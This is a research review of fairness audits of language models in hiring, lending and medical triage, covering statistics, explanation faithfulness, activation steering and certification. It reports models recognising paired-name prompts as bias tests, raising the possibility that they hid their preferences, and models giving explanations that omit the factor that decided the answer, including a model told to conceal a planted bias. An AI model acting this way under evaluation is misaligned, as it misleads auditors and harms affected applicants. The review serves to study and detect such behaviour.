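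*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers took twelve name-free profiles in each field from the AgentFairBench materials and put 40 different names on them. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each application, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four. The researchers made 40,726 requests in all.

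The researchers had planned 36 comparisons, covering three racial groups and women in each field and format, and none was significant after correction. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', about half of Lukk's figure for aid. The difference in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excludes gaps wider than about half a percentage point. The rankings were less precise. After collecting more data, the researchers could rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the 0.067 places Lukk had found for Asian applicants in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

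Vohra and Ravikiran checked the sensitivity of the ranking test by planting disparities of known size. The test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Listing order did affect the rankings, with applications at the top of the list gaining 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The margin of error is too wide to show that order matters more than race or gender, but order matters at least about as much in these data.

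The researchers also showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the applications had been identical except for names associated with different races, the models always picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options. When they answered in their own words, they described it as a bias test 89 per cent of the time. They identified disguised tests as bias tests 70 per cent of the time with the list and 2 per cent without it. The 70 per cent is misleading because the list evidently suggested the answer. The models also picked that option for 74 per cent of similar prompts that contained no demographic contrast.

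The experiment can't show whether the models recognised an obvious test and hid their preferences or simply judged equal applications to deserve equal ranks. They ranked identical applications equally every time, which the instructions allowed. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which may support the second explanation, but they also called those prompts bias tests 89 per cent of the time. A model's answer in a later session doesn't show that it had considered the purpose of the request while ranking.

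### Pain treatment

In medicine, auditors have run the same cases on models five years apart. *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) describes 50 patients who ought to receive an opioid, and signals race and gender through labels, names and pronouns. GPT-3's average probability of refusing treatment was 24.8 per cent for White men and 26.6 per cent for Black women. That difference is highly statistically significant, but the probability of refusal never exceeded 36.6 per cent, so GPT-3's most likely answer was always to treat. *Q-Pain* also reported significant differences for GPT-2, but most of them have since turned out to be no clearer than the effect of a paraphrase.

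In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) reused the 50 cases and added six of their own. They tested 17 models, some with more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 24 configurations. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. For the 50 reused cases, the models also chose a high or low dose. Young and Matthews compared the responses for seven combinations of race and sex with those for a White man. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others used names to suggest them.

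None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole study. When the researchers corrected within each configuration separately, six were significant, and all six showed higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. The largest difference in ratings was 0.17 points, and the largest in opioid offers was about 10 percentage points. Four of the six came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so they are not six independent findings.

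The study is much better evidence about pain ratings than about opioids. On the 50 older cases, the researchers could rule out any difference in ratings larger than about a quarter of a point. For the least certain comparisons, they could not exclude differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid or chose the high dose. An earlier part of the study, with four models and only six cases, could not exclude differences of about 20 points. Among human patients in one emergency department, 45 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men received an opioid. If a model reproduced a gap of that size, it might not be detected in the least certain comparisons. Most comparisons were more precise, and 170 of the 238 on offering an opioid excluded differences above 5 points. But nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered White men an opioid at least 95 per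 cent of the time, so other groups could hardly have been offered one more often.

The choice of model made a far larger difference than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6 per cent of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93 per cent. The clinician who wrote the cases had specified the low dose for all of them. DeepSeek offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often with reasoning turned on. Some of the variation between models may come from differences in the software that ran them.

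Young and Matthews used two names for each group on their own six cases, and their results show that one name is not enough. Gemma gave "Greg Baker", one of the two White men, the lowest average pain rating of all sixteen names. The average rating for patients from the other groups was 0.133 points higher than for Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than for the other White man, "Todd Walsh". An auditor who used only Greg Baker might have reported a small bias against White men.

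### The tone of replies

A model can give everyone the same decision but explain it differently. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions asking for career advice and put each to Llama-3.1-70B and an early-2024 version of GPT-4 under eight identities, such as "a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", when advising younger men, while Llama's replies varied more widely in how positive they sounded.

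These differences are weak evidence of unequal treatment. The researchers collected only one reply for each combination of question and identity, so they could not measure how much replies to the same prompt vary by chance. They also measured tone by counting words from fixed lists, which can't show whether "You might ask for a raise" is less confident than "ask for a raise" or just more polite.

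Keita and colleagues also had their models write short recommendations. The female versions contained more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness. But when only the name line of the résumé changed, just one of 16 measures of warmth and assertiveness changed significantly, and in the opposite direction. The models were mostly responding to words like "empathetic" that the researchers had put into the résumés, and partly repeating them.

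### Why the audits disagree

The table compares the audits of decisions.

| Audit | Models | Cue | Answer | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logé and colleagues | GPT-2, GPT-3 | Labels with names | Probability of refusing pain treatment | White men (GPT-3) |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Labels or names | Probability of "yes" | Women, minorities, younger people |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and others | Names or colleges | Interview, with company details | Black and female candidates |
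| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 2023 to 2026 | Names | Interview, with job advertisement | White and male names in GPT-3.5; Black and female names, or neither, in later models |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and others | Names, pronouns, descriptions | Salary | Men |
| Lukk | 14 models, including GPT-5.4 | Names | Rating or ranking | Minorities in ratings; White over Asian applicants in rankings |
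| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and others | Names | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No difference after correction |
| Young and Matthews | 17 models, up to late 2026 | Labels or names | Pain rating, opioid | No difference after study-wide correction |

Gao and colleagues tested most directly whether newer models behave differently, because they gave every model the same prompt and the same kind of pairs. But the reversal they found depends on a single older model. Claude 2.0 also dates from 2023 and already favoured minorities, so the year of release can't be the whole explanation. Models from the same family also differ. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, showed no significant gap.

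Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour, often using people's ratings of its answers. Tamkin and colleagues had already suggested that this could happen if the raters' preferences differed from those of the average American voter, or if training meant to counter racism and sexism overcorrected. These explanations are conjecture, because neither team compared the same model before and after post-training.

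The effect of context has better support. Karvonen and Marks changed the company details while keeping the models and résumés the same, so the details must have caused the new gaps. It is less clear why. The researchers suspected the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but gaps of similar size remained when they removed it. The added details may instead have put more candidates close to the pass mark, where even a slight preference can change the decision. Comparing the models' probabilities of "yes" under the two prompts would help to test this.

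Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without any description of a company, so their result doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks. Newer models might still show a gap if the prompts included those details. All these audits test general-purpose models with prompts that researchers wrote, rather than the products that employers buy. They therefore can't show whether Workday, which sells AI screening software to large companies, discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face those claims.

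Results can also depend on the cue used to signal a group. Explicit labels produced larger effects than names in Claude 2.0. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a bias against minorities that labels would hide, but they found no such bias, and the six differences that survived the narrower correction all came from labels. Tonneau and colleagues showed that different cues for the same group can even produce effects in opposite directions. The null results from 2026 come only from tests of names and labels, so they are weak evidence about how the same models respond to dialect or neighbourhood. Llama-3.1-8B, which favoured Black names most in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, was also the model that denied far more mortgages when given the figures for a Hispanic neighbourhood instead of a White one.

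The evidence on response format is also mixed. Lukk found a reversal between rating and ranking in requests for aid, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not find one in hiring, lending or triage. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's requests on their five models, the effects were in the same direction as Lukk's, but the margins of error included zero. Their instructions allowed equal ranks, so a reversal might still appear when a model has to put one applicant first.

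Choosing a candidate and estimating a salary seem to differ more. Lukk describes a study by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred female names when they picked from a list of candidates, but gave women lower salaries when they assessed one candidate at a time. The tasks differ in both the question and the number of candidates, so the study doesn't show which caused the reversal. One untested explanation is that a model treats a salary estimate as a forecast. Women earn less than comparable men, so an accurate forecast would reproduce that gap, while a recommendation to interview someone has no such fact to match. An employer who used the forecast to set pay would still pay women less.

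Mistakes in an audit's design can also create a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether rewording their instructions changed the results, and under one rewording Black applicants scored 0.32 standard deviations lower than White applicants. This happened because their schedule for assigning names had given the Black names weaker applications in that part of the study. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect fell to 0.01 standard deviations.

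## Do a model's stated reasons or internal states show what it used?

An attribute swap can show that a cue changed a decision, but the auditor has to think of the cue first, and the swap doesn't show why the cue mattered. The model's stated reasoning and internal states may provide further evidence. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can check whether it mentions race or sex. An auditor with access to a model's internals can also alter how the model represents race or sex, without having to choose a name or dialect to signal either one.

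### Explanations that omit the deciding factor

An early study by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out what drove its answer. They asked models ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups and added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), this evidence gave a model something to cite in defence of a stereotyped choice. Turpin and colleagues found that models made such choices without mentioning the social group.

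In a similar example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates with different strengths was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age, but never gender.

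In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation *incomplete* if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites a factor that did not. An explanation can be both. On a medical question that Matton and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never mentioned the patient's mental state, which affected its answer most, but nearly always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had little effect.

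A model's explanation can also leave out an influence that isn't a prejudice. In another of Matton and colleagues' questions, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the model has to say which is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, saying the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered a trained caution about stereotypes, which the explanation left out.

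Newer models still give incomplete explanations. Luo and colleagues added a user's passing suggestion to multiple-choice questions. When the suggestion changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged it in about 23 per cent of cases and Gemma 4 12B in 12 per cent, after adjusting for chance.

Their remedy is to delete everything the explanation does not credit and ask the model again. On Turpin and colleagues' questions, this cut the number of influential but unmentioned factors from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B. It did not reduce the number for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations credited different factors from one run to the next. The method also leaves in any proxy that the explanation credits, such as a postcode.

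### Searching for factors that a model does not mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, combined paired edits with a check of the explanations. Their program looks for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasoning:

1. OpenAI's o3 reads 30 varied applications and proposes factors that might affect a decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
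2. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one that promotes the factor and one that plays it down or removes it. A third model discards factors whose two versions also differ in other ways, which eliminated 42 per cent of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides on the unedited applications. If it cites a factor in more than 30 per cent of its explanations, the program drops that factor.
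4. The tested model decides on both versions, starting with about 200 pairs and continuing with larger samples. McNemar's test, corrected for the number of factors, shows whether the flips favour one version.
5. The program also drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30 per cent of its explanations for flipped decisions.

The researchers tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table shows how many had each unmentioned preference.

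| Task | Applications | For women | For racial or ethnic minorities | Other preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models | 5 models | Spanish ability (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models | 2 models | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 models | 4 models | None |

The gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. None of the unmentioned preferences favoured men or White applicants.

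A model missing from the table's count may still have the preference, because the program stops testing a factor once the model cites it often. In Grok's admissions decisions, the program found no unmentioned preferences, but it had dropped 87 per cent of the proposed factors for this reason. Grok openly counted some applicants' backgrounds as an advantage that "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it mentioned such details but called them irrelevant. The program can treat that disclaimer as a citation too, although the disclaimer doesn't show that the detail had no effect.

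In one of the clearest loan results, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed pairs of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of its responses where the two decisions differed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive objection in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

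Each explanation can look plausible in isolation, as in a pair of loan applications that differed in the applicant's ethnicity. The applicant was a janitor with a reported income of $156,564. When the application described the applicant as Caucasian, Claude called the income inconsistent with the job, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the loan. When it described the applicant as African American, Claude called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan.

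However, the 12.4 per cent may exaggerate how often Claude omitted a factor that had decided the case. The researchers collected one answer per version at a temperature of 0.7, so some decisions would have flipped by chance. Typically, 5 to 20 per cent of pairs flipped, although no net gap exceeded 6 points. If religion did not cause a flip, the explanation need not mention it. The 3.7-point net gap isn't exaggerated in this way, because chance flips should cancel out.

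To test whether the program can detect concealed biases, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. They told the model to conceal the bias in 40 cases and to state it in another 40. The program detected 34 of the concealed biases and correctly filtered out all 40 stated ones. It may detect fewer of the biases that models learn in training, which could be weaker or less consistent than those they are instructed to follow.

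Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.4 percentage points higher when the application was in formal language, and 4.8 points higher when the applicant seemed proficient in English. A casual tone seems a poor reason to refuse a loan, so it is easy to defend a requirement that decisions stay the same when only the tone changes. English proficiency may be relevant to a job that involves writing reports, but in a loan application it could act as a proxy for national origin.

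### Changing gender or race inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a list of numbers, called *activations*. If we treat the list as a position in space, a concept such as gender may correspond roughly to a direction in that space. A *steering vector* is such a direction. For example, adding a steering vector for gender to the activations makes the model process a text as if the text were more feminine, without changing the words.

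Cyberey and colleagues use steering vectors to test whether a model meets an invariance requirement for gender or race. Their audit works as follows:

1. Extract the direction. The researchers run the model on sentences with varying amounts of masculine or feminine language. They compare the activations, giving more weight to sentences that the model itself associates strongly with one gender. For race, they use texts in African American English and standard English.
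2. Neutralise the application. They remove any explicit gender or race from the text, then subtract whatever signal remains along that direction in the activations.
3. Shift the activations by a chosen amount *λ*, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). They scale this range to match the strength of the signal in ordinary sentences.
4. Plot the output against *λ* and fit a straight line. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to the concept.

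If *h* stands for the activations, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$h'=(h-\rho\,\hat v)+\lambda v,\qquad \rho=(h-\bar h_0)\cdot\hat v$$

where *v* is the steering vector, *v̂* is the same direction scaled to length 1, and *h̄*<sub>0</sub> is the average for neutral sentences. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, the neutral average were (0, 0), and *v* were (2, 0). An application at (0.6, 3) would first move to (0, 3), and then to (1, 3) for *λ* = 0.5. If the probability of a "bad credit" verdict fell steadily from 45 per cent at *λ* = −1 to 35 per cent at *λ* = 1, the sensitivity would be −5 points.

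Cyberey and colleagues applied this to criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis, using open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In admissions and diagnosis, most models showed gaps below 1 point with both steering and text edits, so steering does not reveal a bias everywhere. In credit scoring and trials, steering often revealed much larger gaps than text edits did. The table gives four examples. A positive figure means that women, or Black defendants, were more likely to get the bad outcome.

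| Outcome and model | Explicit label | Names or dialect | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Bad credit, Fin-Llama3 | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |
| Conviction, Llama-3.1-8B | −14.44 | −1.41 | +3.21 |
| Conviction, Saul-7B | −14.70 | +2.91 | +19.66 |

An auditor who changed only the gender label would have found almost no effect on Llama's credit scores, while steering suggests a clear preference for women. The two effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the text edits measure the gap between two groups, while the steering figure is the change for one unit of *λ*, which covers half the distance from masculine to feminine.

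The results for convictions are harder to interpret. When the text stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points. But steering towards "black" made all four convict more often. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models do not always associate a dialect with the group the researchers assigned to it. If so, the race vector, which comes from dialect, may partly represent a way of writing instead of race.

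A second race vector, built from texts that people wrote in the voice of different racial identities, also raised conviction rates in all four models. But for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, the increase was 4.62 points, compared with 19.66 for the first vector. Because both vectors raised conviction rates, the result is less likely to be a fluke, but the size of the effect evidently depends on how the auditor builds the vector.

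### What a model could use and what it does use

A more basic objection is that steering may put a model into a state that no real application would produce. A changed decision would then show that the model could use gender if someone altered its activations, but not whether it does so when it reads an application.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A network's internal state is a list of four numbers, and the network assigns an input to class A if any of three later units is active. One of these units adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the total is above zero. Class A inputs produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). That unit is inactive for all four states.

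Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's total is then 0.5, so it becomes active and flips the decision to A, while the other two units stay inactive. The flip comes from a route that the network never uses on its natural inputs. Grant and colleagues also found that several common kinds of internal edit move real models outside their natural range of states. They stress that this is often harmless, for example when later layers ignore the difference.

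Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same internal state as steering. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the number of possible prompts is limited while activations can vary continuously, so even a tiny random change would almost surely produce a state that no prompt can. The proof doesn't show whether some real input comes close enough to have the same effect, which is what an auditor needs to know.

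Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often internal edits succeed by an unnatural route. In four language models, they planted hidden routes that were inactive on ordinary test sentences, then trained a search for a direction that switched the model between "he" and "she". With the three more visible kinds of route, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful edits got most of their effect from the planted route. Standard measures of how far an edited state lay from natural ones did not reliably identify these edits.

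The problem was much rarer in models without planted routes. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on detectably unnatural activity. But in Qwen2.5-7B, which Cyberey and colleagues also audited, about 30 per cent of successful edits on a grammar task did so, though only when Liu and Chen had barred the search from using the genuine direction. Cyberey and colleagues' method is probably less prone to this problem than such a search, because it does not choose the direction that changes decisions most. The risk remains, however, because Grant and colleagues' example also uses a simple average.

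Steering may distort a model's answers less if it stays close to the activations the model naturally produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared two ways of steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activations in a straight line, as most steering does, produced patterns of answers unlike the model's normal ones. Following the curved surface on which the model's natural activations lie kept the answers much closer to normal.

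In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study, changing a racially associated name produced no gap in approvals, but steering the model's activations along a race direction did affect its credit decisions. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found no feature that represented race. They suggest that the model spreads information about race across many features. Steering may instead have produced a racial signal that the names never do. The name test is direct evidence of how the model treats those names, while the steering result suggests that the model could use racial information, which is a reason to test other cues.

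In a credit-scoring test, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the gender label in 1,000 applicant profiles with first names, using American birth records to measure how strongly each name is associated with one sex. With the names most strongly associated with each sex, Llama's gap was 4.26 points, close to the 5.11 from steering. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the result with names was the reverse of the result with gender labels and agreed with steering. Names are real inputs, so these results are much better evidence of actual use than steering alone.

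The match is less close for other names. When the researchers included names up to 10 per cent less exclusive to one sex, Llama's gap fell to 1.26 points. This steep fall suggests the most exclusive names may differ in more than gender. Popular names such as Michael tend to have a few holders of the other sex, so the most exclusive names may be rarer or more typical of particular ethnic groups.

Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering changed how much weight the model gave to factors other than gender, such as credit history or length of employment. They estimated the share of the variation in credit verdicts that each factor explained. Steering barely changed these shares, by at most 0.01, while gender labels changed them by up to 0.02 and names by up to 0.07. The vector could still carry something besides gender that the profiles do not record, such as how friendly the applicant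 seems.

Removing a signal can be better evidence that a model actually uses it than adding one, provided the auditor has already found a gap on real inputs. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring models, removing a signal shrank the racial gap. The edit may still put the model in an unnatural state, but it helps explain a gap that occurs on real inputs. Both kinds of edit require access to a model's internals, so outside auditors can rarely run them on commercial models such as Claude or GPT.

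## What does it prove when no discrimination is found?

An audit may find no discrimination because the model is fair or because the audit was too small to detect unfairness. Suppose an auditor replaces White names with Black names on 1,000 loan applications and 150 decisions change, 84 against the Black names and 66 in their favour. McNemar's statistic is 18² / 150 = 2.16, below the significance threshold of 3.84, so the auditor reports no significant difference.

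The approval rate was still 1.8 percentage points lower under the Black names. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, runs from −0.6 to 4.2 points. So the model may be fair, or it may turn down as many as 84 extra people a year at a bank with 2,000 applications from Black customers. "No difference detected" is accurate in both cases, but "no difference larger than 4.2 points" is more useful because readers can decide whether a gap that size would matter.

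### How small a gap could the audit detect?

Before running an audit, the auditor can calculate its *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true gap that the test would probably find. "Probably" usually means in 80 per cent of repeated audits. For paired yes-or-no decisions it is approximately

$$\text{MDE}\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{r}{n}}$$

where *r* is the flip rate and *n* the number of pairs. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5 per cent threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With 1,000 pairs and a flip rate of 15 per cent, the result is 3.4 points. With 100 pairs it is 10.8 points, and to detect a gap of 1 point the auditor would need almost 12,000 pairs. A steadier model is easier to audit. If only 2 per cent of decisions flipped, 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of 1.3 points.

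The auditor can also reduce the noise by running each application several times. Morla and colleagues simulated the trade-off between the number of profiles and the number of runs for the moderate shift that their hiring test had only a 66 per cent chance of detecting. Using 50 profiles with two runs each, or 36 with three, would raise the chance to 97 per cent at almost the same cost. They recommend three runs because the third also improves the estimate of the noise.

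### Equivalence tests

An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no gap and looks for evidence against it, so a small audit passes easily. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the gap is too large. The auditor chooses a margin in advance, say 3 points, and concludes that the gap is smaller only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the margin. (An interval of 90 per cent gives a 5 per cent chance of error on each side.)

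In the example, the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.2 to 3.8 points, so the audit fails the equivalence test. It also finds no significant difference, so the question remains open. If the auditor tests 10,000 applications and the flips split in the same proportions, 840 to 660, the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 2.4 points and the model passes the equivalence test. McNemar's statistic is then 21.6, so the gap is also highly significant. The two results are compatible because the model puts Black applicants at a real disadvantage of less than 3 points.

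Statistical tests can't determine whether a 3-point difference is tolerable, and an auditor who chooses the margin after seeing the data can pass almost any model. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin beforehand, at the disparities published in an earlier study. They had to increase their hiring rankings from 150 sets of applications to 750 before the result fell within that margin.

### Planted bias

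These calculations assume that the audit works as intended. An auditor can check this by planting a bias of known size and seeing whether the audit detects it.

Suppose a model approves 600 of 1,000 applications under the Black names, and the 150 flips split 75 to 75. The auditor picks 50 of the 600 approvals at random and changes them to denials, which plants a gap of 5 points. About 44 of those 50 applicants were also approved under the White name, so their pairs become new flips against the Black name. The other 6 were approved only under the Black name, so their pairs are no longer flips. The split is now about 119 to 69, McNemar's statistic is 13.3, and the test detects the bias. If the auditor instead plants a gap of 2 points, the statistic is about 2.4 and the test misses the bias.

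The planted bias has to be about as large as the bias that matters. Morla and colleagues check their software with a dummy model that deducts 25 points out of 100 from applicants with Black female names. The largest significant gap they found in a real model was 2.7 points, so the check shows that the software works but not that it can detect gaps of realistic size. In Vohra and Ravikiran's triage rankings, the smallest planted disparity they clearly detected was 0.25 places, nearly four times the published disparity they were looking for.

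Changing the recorded decisions tests the statistics but can't reveal whether the applications were poorly chosen. In Morla and colleagues' lending test, Claude Haiku approved 93.8 per cent of the applications written to be borderline. With so few applicants near the pass mark, a biased model might produce few flips. Llama 3.1 8B approved 56 per cent of the same applications, so finding no discrimination in its decisions is better evidence. An auditor can test the whole audit by planting bias in the model, for example by instructing it to favour one group, and then repeating every step.

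### No flips in 300 pairs

Sometimes no decision flips at all. Suppose an auditor draws 300 applications at random, swaps the name on each, and sees no flips. If the true flip rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If more than about 1 per cent of decisions flipped, a sample of 300 pairs would show no flips less than 5 per cent of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the flip rate is below about 1 per cent. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 pairs with no flips. A single flip among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. The gap in approval rates can't exceed the flip rate, so the same bound applies to it.

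The bound applies only to applications and names drawn the same way as the sample. If the auditor sampled last year's applicants in Ohio, the bound does not cover next year's applicants in Texas. It is also much weaker for small groups. If 5 per cent of applicants are over 70, the sample contains about 15 of them, and the bound on their flip rate is 18 per cent.

Finding no discrimination in a random sample also does not rule it out in rare cases. If the decision flips for one possible application in a million, 300 random draws have a 0.03 per cent chance of including such an application. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) gives real examples from networks that predict whether a bank's customers will open a savings account. For four of these networks, changing the customer's age produced a flip rate of 0 per cent across 100 rounds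 of 100 random records, but a search program called PyCT found a customer in each network whose prediction depended on age.

A search also found a flip in every network that other researchers had retrained to remove discrimination, even though the retraining had reduced the sampled flip rate from 9.33 per cent to between 1.00 and 2.61 per cent.

### When a search finds nothing

When a deliberate search for failures finds none, the result is harder to interpret than a clean result from random testing, because the inputs tried are not a random sample. No formula can convert 10,000 unsuccessful attempts to find a failure into a bound on the flip rate. The result shows only that this method found no failure among the inputs it could reach within its search budget.

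How much a clean result proves depends on the method. Huang and colleagues ran PyCT on 25 small networks and compared it with Fairify, an older program. PyCT found flips in 23 of them and Fairify in 19. But on one credit-scoring network, PyCT tried 1,500 starting records over more than 14 hours and found nothing, while Fairify found a flip within its 30-minute limit. PyCT varied only the applicant's sex in the records it was given, whereas Fairify could also vary everything else. An auditor who used only PyCT would have reported no discrimination in this network.

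Maity and colleagues accept a similar weakness in their gradient attack, which stops after a fixed number of steps so that another auditor can reproduce the result. An auditor can measure a search's strength by running it on copies of the model with planted failures, including rare ones. If the search misses most of those, finding no discrimination in the real model is weak evidence that there is none.

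### Proving that no pair flips

*Certification* replaces the search with a proof. It usually aims to prove that changing the protected attribute would not change the decision on any application in a defined region of inputs, including applications nobody has submitted yet.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) presents a way to try to prove that a small neural network does not discriminate. The program makes two copies of the network and gives them the same applicant with different values of the protected attribute. A constraint solver then searches for an applicant for whom the copies give different decisions. The solver either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

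These networks are difficult to check because each neuron has two modes, passing on its weighted sum if that is positive and outputting zero otherwise. With *n* neurons, there may be 2ⁿ combinations of modes to consider. When Biswas and Rajan gave whole networks to the solver, it settled only one of 25 within 30 hours.

Fairify divides the inputs into regions, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, and simplifies the network separately for each. Suppose a neuron computes 2*u* − *v* − 5, and within some region *u* lies between 0 and 1 and *v* between 2 and 4. The largest possible value is 2 − 2 − 5 = −5, so the neuron always outputs zero in that region, and Fairify can delete it there without changing any decision.

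The 25 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons. Fairify reached a verdict on 19 of them within 30 minutes each, and on three more when the researchers allowed an hour and used smaller regions. It found a flip in all 22, so it did not certify any network as fair.

This is partly because the property is strict. A single flip is enough to fail the whole network, and one of those found concerned an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. The results for separate regions are more informative. In the credit-scoring network on which PyCT found nothing, Fairify certified 199 of 201 regions and found flips in the other two. But the share of regions certified is not the share of applicants covered, since some regions contain hardly anyone. The census networks needed 16,000 regions, and Fairify got through less than 5 per cent of them in half an hour.

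If the solver takes too long on a region, Fairify also deletes neurons that were inactive in 1,000 simulated cases but might be active in others. Any certificate then applies to the reduced network, so the developer would have to use that network in place of the original.

Huang and colleagues' program PyFair also joins two copies of a network, but they prove a stronger theoretical claim. If PyFair encodes the network and the permitted inputs exactly, and explores every path through the calculation, then finding no flip proves that none exists. They tested it on five credit-scoring networks that they had made fair by setting every weight attached to the applicant's age to zero. With a limit of 30 minutes per network, PyFair certified one of 24 neurons in 40 seconds and one of 23 neurons in 1,798 seconds, two seconds before the limit. It ran out of time on the other three, which had 64, 114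 and 138 neurons.

Inspecting the weights would have shown that all five did not use age. The completeness claim is correct, but in practice it applied only to the smallest networks. It also concerns the network as a mathematical function, and rounding when a computer runs the network could in principle change a borderline decision.

### A certificate for each applicant

A proof of fairness for each person who applies may be enough for a bank, even without one that covers every conceivable applicant. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) developed a method for producing such individual proofs. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) calls this guarantee local individual fairness, as opposed to global individual fairness, which covers the entire input space.

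A regulator first writes a rule for who counts as similar. For example, two people might be similar if they match on every category except race and their numerical attributes, such as income, differ by no more than a small amount. One network, the *encoder* *g*, converts each applicant into a list of numbers, and a separate classifier makes the decision from that list. Certifying the decision on applicant *x* takes two steps. The first is to compute how far the list can move when *x* is replaced by any similar person *x′*:

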